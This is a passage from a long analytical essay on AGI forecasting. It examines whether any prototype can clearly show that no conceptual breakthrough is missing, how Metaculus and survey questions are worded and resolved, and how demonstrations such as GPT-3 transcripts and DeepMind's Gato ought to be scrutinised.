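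A model with no storage points could score at most 90, so a score above 95 requires more than half of those points. If earning them requires a breakthrough, Khoja's forecast implies at least a 50% chance that somebody will make it and build it into a released model by the end of 2028. He may be right, but steady progress on vision and hearing is not evidence for that part of the forecast.

### Showing that nothing is missing

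Even if somebody solves continual learning, the resulting system might not meet the strict criterion, which requires it to be clear that *no* other idea is missing, including ideas nobody has thought to list. Solving any number of parts doesn't quite prove this, because a single missing part would refute it.

Some invented numbers give a sense of the difficulty. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary work to close six gaps. Suppose a person is 95% sure about each of the six, and treats them as independent. The chance that they are right about all six is

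0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

Suppose the person also thinks it 80% likely that the list is complete. Then the chance that nothing else is missing is

0.74 × 0.80 ≈ 59%.

The six judgements aren't independent, because better vision would help with several of the gaps, and this raises the combined figure. But even if a person is very confident about each item, it can still fall well short of "clearly".

Yudkowsky makes a broader objection in his 2017 fire-alarm essay. He argues that it is hard to guess how many insights AGI still needs, and that it will be just as hard after the next breakthrough. People are unlikely to understand AGI well enough to count the missing insights until they have them all. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls remaining is 20.

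The comparison fits if research is like rolling a die, where nineteen failures don't change the odds on the twentieth roll, but not if it is like working through a complete list of ten problems, where solving nine leaves one. Real research is somewhere in between, so Yudkowsky probably overstates the point. We should expect more gaps if past breakthroughs kept exposing ones that nobody had suspected, but the number left is probably small if they kept closing known gaps and exposed few new ones.

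Yudkowsky supports his pessimism with two stories about experts. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but oversaw the first one in 1942. Both stories have a historical basis, though the second is weaker than it sounds.

The first comes from Wright himself, who told it in a 1908 speech in France and added that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He had made the remark after a discouraging season in which the brothers' glider produced far less lift than they had expected from the published tables. Within months they had built a wind tunnel and worked out better figures, and in 1902 they solved the problem of controlling turns. So Wright knew roughly what was wrong but badly misjudged how long it would take to fix.

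The Fermi story goes back to the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of a conversation in early 1939, a few weeks after news of nuclear fission had reached America. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten per cent. The uncertainty was about a fact of nature, whether splitting uranium atoms release enough neutrons to split others. By that spring, experiments by Fermi, Szilard and others had shown that they do release neutrons. Somebody who gives 10% to ten different things should expect one of them to happen, so this is hardly an expert failing to see what was in front of him. (Yudkowsky adds that he believes Fermi later put usable nuclear power fifty years off, but says he has lost the reference.)

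These stories are also a biased sample, because people retell them when the experts were wrong. Yudkowsky grants that others said flight was decades away when it was, and nobody collects those remarks. A more modest point still holds: "I don't see how to do it" feels much the same fifty years before an invention as two years before, so an expert who says it has told us little about the date.

### When a trend seems to lead to AGI

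One can also ask whether known methods might produce AGI without new ideas, rather than counting the ideas that are missing. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce the quick judgements people make, and that developers could combine it with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. He argued that alignment researchers should plan for this because it might work, though he didn't claim to know that it would.

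If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky's puzzle is less of an obstacle than it looks. People can't count the missing pieces because they don't understand intelligence, but developers may be able to build it without understanding it, just as evolution produced it without any understanding. A small system could then be evidence that nothing is missing if its abilities grew steadily as it was made larger and the trend led to AGI.

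The best-known version of this is the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern defended after GPT-3. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, breaks the argument into four steps:

1. More computing power and data will keep reducing a language model's loss (its error in predicting text), with no new ideas required.
2. This could continue until the only error left is true randomness in the text.
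3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict a debate between leading economists, for instance, it would have to come up with their arguments.
4. The abilities arrive fast enough to matter.

The first three steps could all be true and AGI could still be out of reach, because improving the models might take too much computing power. Companies can pay for ten times as much computing power to make a model noticeably more capable, but nobody will ever pay for 10^100 times as much. nost accepted the first three steps and doubted the last.

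Enthusiasts defended the fourth step by saying that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2. The post disputed how much the tests could show. On most tasks GPT-3, working from a few examples in its prompt, did about as well as BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either the prompts hid most of what GPT-3 could do, or the enormous increase in size had helped very little. The post, which nost published as an abandoned draft and no longer fully endorsed, predicted that larger language models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills.

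That prediction looks wrong about the systems that followed, though it may be right about scaling alone. On the ten-ability test, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7. But reasoning models came between the two, and Khoja and Hiscott class those as a standard breakthrough. A forecaster in 2021 who expected larger models to learn to reason would have been right about the outcome but missed an idea it seems to have required. Before treating a trend as support for the strict criterion, a person should check that it measures the relevant ability (falling loss alone doesn't) and that it reaches the required level at an affordable price.

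### When every item on a list is solved

A prototype might instead support the strict criterion by having every ability on a list of requirements. A list is easier to check than a long extrapolation, but it relies on the judgment of whoever wrote it.

Another author might list different abilities. A sceptic might name planning at several levels (to make a sandwich you must get bread, and to get bread you must walk to the kitchen), learning from a handful of examples, coping with situations unlike anything in training, and being reliable enough to work unsupervised. The ten-ability test covers some of these, but it gives only one point for planning and none for needing few examples during training. Reliability is not a separate item either, although a system may be right 90% of the time in a job that requires 99.999%.

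The psychological theory behind the ten abilities may also miss some abilities. Psychologists found its categories by studying how people's test scores vary together. An ability that nearly every healthy adult has to about the same degree produces little variation, so it may never show up as a category. People also forget to list these abilities for a machine, because they have never met anybody without them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their list isn't exhaustive. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, doubts that a full score would be enough for AGI, and writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that some of the missing abilities will be hard to benchmark.

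A system can also satisfy a checklist item without having the ability the item is meant to test. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which developers use a strength to cover a weakness. A model with a huge context window can seem to have a long-term memory, and one that looks things up on the internet can seem to recall facts reliably. Both workarounds are useful, and an employer may not care how the work gets done, but they can hide a weakness that will reappear on a longer task.

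Separate solutions must also work together. Combining the parts of Legg's proto-AGI required no major new idea, but continual learning might be harder to integrate because a system that keeps changing its own parameters can lose skills it already had.

### When experts can see how to build the rest

The remaining kind of support is testimony from the people who build these systems. If they know how to finish them, perhaps no conceptual breakthrough is needed. Goertzel thought he knew how in 2010, and he was wrong or at least very early. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. This comes close to claiming that the strict criterion had been met, but he offered no prototype that outsiders could check, and when he discussed GPT-6 later that year, he emphasised that people wanted memory.

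Most of the other prominent figures think something is missing, and several point to memory or continual learning. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named memory in August 2025. He has said that one or two big breakthroughs are still needed, and Todd reports him saying in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and he listed the lack of continual learning among the deficiencies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees that there is a gap but makes it sound small. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, he said that many ideas close to existing ones might fill it, such as updating a model's parameters while it works.

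LeCun and Sutskever expect larger changes. LeCun doubts the whole approach of learning mainly from text, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. Sutskever doesn't expect scaling alone to be enough.

All of these people have an interest in the answer, and their answers match what their organisations do. The two who see the largest gap run companies founded to do new research, while Altman and Amodei raise enormous sums to scale up existing methods. They may all be sincere, since people who believe in scaling will naturally work on it. But their interest in the answer is a reason not to settle the question by counting how many famous people take each side.

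In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question was about method, not dates, so the result doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far off, although it is often used that way. Someone who expects one modest breakthrough next year and someone who expects five paradigm shifts over a century would both answer "unlikely". The survey also predates GPT-5, and respondents may have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which were a few months old when the report came out.

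More information might not bring the experts together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, concludes that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. So expert opinion can't make it *clear* that nothing is missing, at least while experts are this divided. It is better evidence that something is missing. Amodei expects powerful AI very soon and Karpathy complains of over-prediction, but both name continual learning, so it probably is a real gap.

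### What results since GPT-5 add

Newer systems have made progress on several of the named gaps. For world modelling, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes some video-generating models as beginning to learn how the physical world works. This mildly supports Khoja and Hiscott's guess that ordinary work would bring progress where there had been none, but it is early, and robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings. According to the same report, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) fail about one attempt in three, so reliability is also an open problem, even though it isn't one of the ten abilities.

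The evidence on continual learning is harder to interpret. In early 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, to beat GPT-5 on the ten-ability test, especially on memory, if it ran in a harness (software that gives a model tools, notes and retries). But he still listed learning from more than about a week of experience as something models did worse than almost all humans.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and it wrote its own software tools during play. The consultancy Forrester concluded, by criteria it had written itself, that AGI had arrived in a "barely competent" form. Yet Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also concedes that what the model learns "dies with the run", and that its best result needed a special harness from OpenAI to improve its memory.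 Learning a new game within one session is impressive, and people had doubted that language models could do it, but it is different from learning a job and still being better at it months later.

Some researchers would reply that the distinction won't matter for long. If a system's sessions last for weeks, and it takes good notes and reads them at the start of the next session, it may do everything an employer wants from a learner. People rely on notebooks too. The objection is that much of what a person learns on a job is never written down. An experienced nurse can often tell that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why, and a new nurse can't do this just by reading the ward's records.

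The ten-ability test may not settle this, because some of its storage tasks are easy for a system with notes, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or repeating a grocery list. A model could earn many of the missing storage points by saving text to a file, in which case Khoja's forecast might come true without the breakthrough that he and Hiscott say it needs. A harder test would put a system in an unfamiliar job for two months, end its sessions every night, and compare its work in the first and last weeks on problems its notes don't cover. If it improved about as much as a new employee would, the most widely acknowledged gap would be closed. Anyone who then thought the strict criterion had been met would still have to say how sure they were that the list was complete.

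## Wording the criterion so that it can be settled

Two people could watch an AI system spend two months in an unfamiliar job and still disagree about whether it had learned the job, so they need to agree beforehand on what would count. Forecasters do this by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that determine how a question is settled. Good criteria specify which system counts, what it must do, who judges it, when the deadline is, and which source settles disputes.

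For the job trial, the question might be: "Before 1 January 2028, will a single AI system, which its developers may not alter during the trial, work for eight weeks in each of five jobs from a list published in advance, and improve in at least four of them by as much as the median new employee, according to a report by a named testing institute?" Whoever writes the question chooses every number in it, and requiring improvement in all five jobs instead of four could easily move forecasters' median date by a year without any change in AI.

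A definition alone may not be enough to settle whether a system counts as AGI. Around New Year 2026, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. A reply in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, rejected the claim and called for clearer milestones. OpenAI's definition refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't list that work or specify a test or a judge, so both sides could keep citing it without settling the dispute.

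Resolution criteria can fail too. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) relied on an annual chatbot contest that had last run in 2019. The forecasting site closed the question as "Ambiguous" in 2025 because the contest no longer existed. Another Metaculus question asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. OpenAI made no such claim, so the question was easy to settle, but we can learn very little about GPT-5 from OpenAI's publicity.

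A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor avoids the first problem. Kurzweil bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the Long Now Foundation will arrange the test and decide the winner, and no other Turing test counts. The bet will therefore have a winner, but an AI could pass a better test elsewhere without affecting the result.

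### The two Metaculus questions

The most widely quoted predicted dates for AGI come from two Metaculus questions, one about the first "weakly general AI" and the other about the "first general AI system". Each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| Question | Condition | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Disputed |
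| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Almost certainly met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Almost certainly met |
| Weakly general AI | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No accepted run |
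| First general AI system | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted trial |
| First general AI system | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| First general AI system | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions across many subjects | Met by leading models |
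| First general AI system | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers rarely publish scores |

Both questions also require the system to be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays. This excludes a bundle of specialist programs behind a single menu. The requirement is less clear for a system that writes and trains its own specialist program when given a new game, as recent agents might.

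Both questions were still open in October 2026. The weaker one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has the same four tests as an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which used them to define AGI itself. Forecasts on the two versions are therefore about nearly the same event, although the titles suggest events years apart.

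The conditions have changed as well. The early version allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders could hardly check because developers don't publish what they train on. That limit was gone by March 2026. The general question used to require at least 75% in every subject of the exam set as well as the 90% average, according to the older wording in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The February 2026 version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the average. These changes make the questions easier to settle, but they also mean that old and new forecasts refer to slightly different things.

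### What holds up the weaker question

In February 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argued that models had met three of the four weak conditions and that only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), which relayed his post, credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT. The SAT claim is correct, because GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics and the threshold was around 600. The Winograd claim names the wrong model, since GPT-3 scored below 80% on Winogrande, the version the question gives as an example. Later models have very probably passed 90%. However, the criteria require a single system to meet all four conditions, so three models that each met one would not settle the question.

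The Turing test is the most disputed of the three. The case that GPT-4.5 passed it rests on the five-minute conversations in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes a much harder contest in which four expert judges each spent 25 minutes with one bot and one person, and the bot had to fool half of them. The post argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. Metaculus's administrators have also said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

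The half-the-judges rule is odd in its own right. A bot that nobody could tell from a person would fool each judge half the time, as if by the toss of a coin. Its chance of fooling at least two judges out of four is

1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16 ≈ 69%,

because one of the sixteen equally likely outcomes has no judge fooled and four have exactly one. A perfect impostor would therefore lose almost a third of the contests it entered. The word "reliably" in the condition is hard to apply to a test like that.

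The bot's instructions also matter. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when Jones and Bergen told it to adopt a particular human persona, and 36% without that guidance. If those rates held against four Loebner judges (they almost certainly wouldn't), the same model would win 94% of contests with the persona and 45% without it. The criteria don't specify which version counts as "the system".

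A machine can also fail by being too capable or too well behaved. Mitsuku's creator, whose chatbot won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, pointed out that a bot that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and look for the polite refusal that developers train into their products. These habits are easy to remove, but somebody has to want to build a convincing impostor and arrange a long contest for it, and there is little money in either.

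The remaining condition is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game. Specialised programs had explored all its rooms by 2018, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. A commenter under *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a discussion from the GPT-4 period, thought it would be amusing if a text-based system failed on this technicality. Current models can see a screen and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, so that limitation no longer applies, but nobody has settled the question with a suitable run. Perhaps nobody has tried very hard, since a laboratory gains nothing commercially from an old Atari game.

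So at least two conditions might be keeping the question unsettled, and people who follow it disagree about which. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds a similar disagreement about the Turing test more broadly. Some people think language models have passed it and show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and others think they haven't passed.

### What holds up the stronger one

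Assembling the model Ferrari will probably be the last condition met, because robots still struggle with fiddly physical work and a detailed model car requires a lot of it. This condition also makes the question a poor guide to AGI as people usually mean it. A system that could do every office job but lacked the dexterity to build the car would be AGI on the definition used here, which covers cognitive tasks, yet the question would stay open.

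The other conditions, by contrast, are too weak. None takes more than a few hours except the Atari game, which belongs to the weaker question, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to run a project for three months. In a tiny prediction market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the probability of yes at 76%. The market's author will settle it by deciding whether the winning system feels general enough to call AGI, which raises the original problem of deciding what counts as AGI.

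Metaculus forecasts suggest that some people don't read the conditions closely. In October 2026 the median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the median gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Together these imply superintelligence in January 2030, but the median for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, ten months later. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,900 for general AI. A few forecasters may expect superintelligence to arrive before an AI can build a model car, as the general AI question requires. It seems likelier that many respond to the words "general AI" and "superintelligent" and have only a rough idea of the conditions.

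How each question is settled is also open to dispute. Either can be settled by a direct demonstration or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet the conditions, so a company might settle one without its system ever playing Montezuma's Revenge. If people contest the weaker question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. On the stronger question, such a vote is a third way to settle it, even without a dispute. If experts are evenly split and he picks two at random, his view wins three quarters of the time, because it loses only when both disagree with him.

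The official date will be the day somebody first described the qualifying system in public, even if the ruling comes much later. This may partly explain why forecasters in October put a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI on dates before 23 September 2026. Some of those forecasts are surely out of date, but a forecaster could coherently believe that a qualifying system already exists and that the ruling has yet to be made.

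### How far wording moves the date

The best way to measure the effect of wording is to compare differently worded questions put to similar people at the same time. In late October 2025, the Metaculus medians were 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the first general AI system, a gap of more than five and a half years. On 26 July 2026, they were 23 August 2028 and October 2032, a gap of just over four years. By October the gap was a little over three years.

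Other groups, with other definitions, give dates much further off.

| Event | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
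| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) sets a very high bar for AGI, which must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in one occupation is enough to delay it. The experts' median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and these experts' 50% date for AGI is some way after 2050.

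The largest gap between wordings is in the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues run. Respondents forecast both high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, which Sarma and colleagues at RAND still treated as the latest large one in early 2026, the median forecasts were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, a difference of 69 years. In the first survey, in 2016, respondents expected the two events in about 44 and 121 years.

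Those two definitions sound almost the same, so people dispute why the dates are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the definition of full automation, which they say "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey doesn't support that explanation, because it told respondents to consider, for both events, whether automation was feasible and not whether anyone had adopted it. It is also hard to see what part of an occupation machines couldn't do if they could do every task better and more cheaply.

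The other explanation is that earlier questions influenced the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had to name one that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. The question about high-level machine intelligence went to different respondents, who were not asked about occupations first.

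Part of the gap may still come from the definitions. Respondents might read "every task" as a list of separate exercises, while "every occupation" includes responsibility, judgement about what to do next, and working with other people. Grace and colleagues did not settle on a cause. A survey could separate the two explanations by randomly splitting respondents into four groups and giving each definition with and without the earlier questions. Without such a survey, the earlier questions look like the larger cause, because definitions this similar shouldn't produce forecasts two generations apart.

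Smaller changes matter too. A survey can ask in which year the chance reaches 50%, or it can name a year and ask for the chance. The second form tends to produce later dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects of this sort can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years within a single definition. That is about as large as the 13 years by which the date for high-level machine intelligence moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a shift that attracted a great deal of attention. (The wording was the same in both, so framing doesn't explain that shift away.)

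Sarma and colleagues trace only part of the dispute about AGI to definitions, including whether people are predicting what AI can do, when organisations will use it, or when it will transform society. The Metaculus figures fit this. Changing from one question to the other moves the median by about three years, while the middle half of the forecast for the stronger question alone runs from March 2028 to October 2036. That range mixes disagreement between forecasters with each one's own uncertainty, but forecasters who agreed on a definition would clearly still disagree about a lot.

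### A question for the strict criterion

The strict criterion is harder to word than any of these, because it concerns what a prototype shows about systems that don't exist yet. A first draft might be:

> Will an AI system first demonstrated before 1 January 2029 clearly show that AGI needs no further conceptual breakthrough?

Almost every word needs a rule.

- "An AI system" means one named version with its harness, which outside testers can run for three months.
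- "AGI" means a system that at least matches the median skilled adult on 95% of a list of cognitive tasks. The list appears with the question and nobody may change it.
- A "conceptual breakthrough" is a method that nobody had described by the day of the demonstration, either in public or in a sealed file lodged with the judges, and without which known methods would not reach AGI for less than a trillion dollars.
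- "Clearly" means with at least 90% confidence.

The criterion includes the sealed file because companies keep methods secret, and an idea isn't missing if a laboratory already has it. It includes the budget because known methods are enough only if somebody can afford to use them. A trillion dollars is arbitrary, but without a stated figure each side could assume a different one.

The draft still doesn't say who decides. There are three obvious ways to do it, and each would give a different question.

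#### An expert panel

Nine experts, named before the demonstration, could spend the three months with the system and then vote. This suits the word "clearly" better than the alternatives do, because whether something is clear depends on whether informed people can see it. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is similar, since it depends on most of a panel agreeing that AGI exists.

Choosing the panel is the difficulty. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which relied on the agreement of "industry experts", one trader refused to bet on the ground that such experts are biased, and wanted a test that a system either passes or fails. Bias isn't even necessary for trouble. If the field is evenly split and the organisers pick nine people at random, a simple majority is a coin toss, and the result shows mainly who was on the panel. Requiring seven votes out of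 nine lowers the chance of a yes to

(36 + 9 + 1)/512 ≈ 9%.

That protects against a lucky draw, but when experts are divided, the result will nearly always be no. A defender of the strict criterion would accept this, since a point on which experts disagree isn't clear. Anyone hoping for a warning has more reason to worry, because experts who believe in a sharp boundary between narrow and general intelligence may vote no on every prototype, however good it is.

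#### A checklist

Once written, a checklist doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The draft could require, say, at least a basic level of each of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, plus success in the job trial.

It is hard to decide how well a system must do on each item of the checklist. If it must match people on every item, the checklist detects AGI rather than a prototype of it. Passing a lower level shows that the abilities exist in crude form, but not that known methods can improve them. One remedy is to also require developers to show, for each item, that more computing power, data or ordinary engineering produced a measurable gain at least twice in a row. Even then, the gains might level off, and the checklist might omit something important.

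Checklists also become outdated. The weak Metaculus question used sensible tests when it was written in 2020, but within a few years the contest used for one had ended, and another relied on a game that few laboratories had any reason to play. It helps to write an easy and a hard version of each item, as *Hurtling through 2026* does with its predictions for that year. A system that meets only the easy version at least shows what is still in dispute. The post's author asked two AI models whether each prediction had come true, which is quick and cheap, but some items depend on whether the author personally considers a game good enough. It would be stranger to ask a model whether its own successor needs a breakthrough.

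#### A judgement after the fact

The test most faithful to the criterion is to wait until somebody has built AGI. Historians of the field can then compare it with the prototype and check whether it contains any essential idea that the prototype's makers lacked. If it doesn't, the prototype had shown how to build AGI, whatever people thought at the time.

Suppose, for example, that the first AGI turns out to be a large language model with reasoning training and some form of continual learning. By the strict criterion, GPT-3 was not a harbinger if those two additions count as new ideas, but it arguably was if historians decide that they were only good engineering. In that case, the strict commenter of 2020 was wrong. The historians would know far more than anyone did in 2020, but they might still disagree about what counts as a new idea.

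The comparison can mislead in other ways. Engineers may use a new idea because it is cheaper, even though the old methods would have worked, which makes a sufficient prototype look insufficient. A prototype may also have had everything it needed without anyone being able to tell at the time. The comparison would then show that nothing was missing, but the prototype would still fail the criterion, which requires the system to have shown this clearly.

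Above all, the verdict comes too late. If the prototype appears in 2028, AGI arrives in 2033, and historians take a year to decide, they will settle the question in 2034, when a warning is no longer needed. If AGI never arrives, the question will never be settled.

A question that settles late is still useful because people can forecast the answer in the meantime. The judgement after the fact can define the right answer, and the panel can state, by 30 June 2029, the probability that this judgement will go in the prototype's favour. The draft question then settles as yes if the panel's median is at least 90%. This gives the question a fixed date, a number that anyone can look up, and a meaning that doesn't depend on how the panel interprets the word "harbinger".

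A median also gives more information than a vote. Medians of 60% and 5% would both settle the question as no, but a government should react quite differently to each. But nobody can score the panel until AGI exists, so its members have no track record on this kind of question and won't acquire one in time. Organisers could add a few shorter-term questions, such as whether a particular gap will narrow within a year without a new method, and give more weight to the members who get those right.

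## Examining what a demonstration shows

A panel that has to rule on a prototype will mostly be looking at demonstrations, and so will everybody else. A demonstration tends to reach the public as a single score or a striking transcript, without the conditions behind it, and those conditions can matter more than the score. Seven questions catch most of what goes wrong:

1. Which version of the system did people test, and who were they?
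2. What did the harness supply?
3. How did the testers choose which outputs to report?
4. Could the test, or something very like it, have been in the training data?
5. How often did the system succeed, and over how wide a range of tasks?
6. What did the success cost?
7. Can other people repeat it?

Few demonstrations come with good answers to all seven questions. For instance, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they have to judge how likely an overlap is.

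### GPT-3 and the choice of outputs

The interviews behind the 2020 exchange took place in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. The interviewer had the model play Stephen Hawking and asked it physics puzzles. In one reply, the model said gravity would take two minutes to stop a bullet fired straight up, which is about right for a fast bullet.

The interviewer later added a note that, in the mode used for the interviews, the game drew its first reply from GPT-2. Anyone who judged GPT-3 by an opening answer was therefore judging the wrong model, and could not have known this from the transcript. The answers also depended on the prompts, as "Hawking" answered well only after several unrelated physics questions. This is a legitimate way to get the best out of a model as long as readers know about it.

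AI Dungeon also lets players "reroll", or discard a reply and ask for another. The interviewer noted the rerolls, but some readers who tried the model were more relaxed about them. One rerolled about once every four or five inputs. Another invented a logic puzzle about "blargs" and "schminkies", liked the first answer, then got nonsense on several rerolls. This reader still concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic.

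A little rerolling goes a long way. Suppose a model gives a sensible answer 30% of the time. Somebody who makes three attempts and keeps the best will have a sensible answer to show

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

of the time, and the transcript will look like the work of a model twice as good.

Sceptics can select in the other direction. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis reported 157 tests from August 2020, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. Marcus and Davis themselves call these totals "essentially meaningless", so the totals don't show that GPT-3 lacked common sense more than half the time. The pair had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably, without recording how many.

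The missing number of dropped tests could change the result substantially. If 50 tests that GPT-3 would have passed were dropped, its success rate on the original pool would be 121 out of 207, or 58%. If 300 such tests were dropped, it would be 371 out of 457, or 81%.

Most of the prompts were run at two settings, one that always returned the likeliest continuation and one that allowed some randomness. One prompt described a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo when the child was born. GPT-3 placed the birth in Barcelona at the first setting and in Tokyo at the second. The grading is also debatable. GPT-3 clearly failed when it wrote that a person who drank cranberry juice mixed with grape juice died. But Marcus and Davis also marked as a failure a continuation in which a diner with no spoon asks to share a neighbour's, because they said nobody does this in a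 restaurant.

The two sets of transcripts are more compatible than they seem. Gwern argued at the time that sampling from a model can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. A selected success is fair evidence that a model can *sometimes* reason, if the question is new, but it is no evidence that the model reasons reliably. A selected failure is equally weak evidence that the model never reasons. A better test would be to choose a list of new questions in advance, ask each one twenty times, and publish every answer.

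It can be hard to tell whether a question is new to the model. One reader of the interviews pointed out that GPT-3 had partly memorised a great deal of web text, which probably included basic physics questions with their answers. OpenAI had tried to keep benchmark questions out of the training data, but reported in its GPT-3 paper that a bug had let some through and that retraining would have cost too much. Puzzles with invented words are safer because the model is less likely to have seen them. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer rerun either set of tests.

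GPT-3 met the any-evidence criterion. The case that it met the weak criterion depends less on these transcripts than on how steadily its abilities had grown with size. It failed the ability list, the strict criterion and any reasonable test of AGI.

### Gato and the counting of tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) reported how well DeepMind's Gato, a single network, did at jobs that normally took separate programs. Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total, partly because it had to run fast enough to control a robot arm.

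Gato's headline result was that it scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. The "experts" were mostly other AI programs that developers had trained on one task each. Half an expert's score is a low bar, and Gato matched or beat the average human score on only 23 Atari games. The 604 tasks are also less varied than they sound, since roughly 250 were levels in a single 3D game environment. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong.

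The training data matters most here because Gato learned by imitating recordings of experts performing those same tasks. A good score therefore shows that one network can hold many skills at once, which was a real finding because people had reason to expect the skills to interfere with each other. A good score doesn't show that the network can learn a new skill, which is what Legg had asked for when he named transfer between games as the sign that human-level AI was close.

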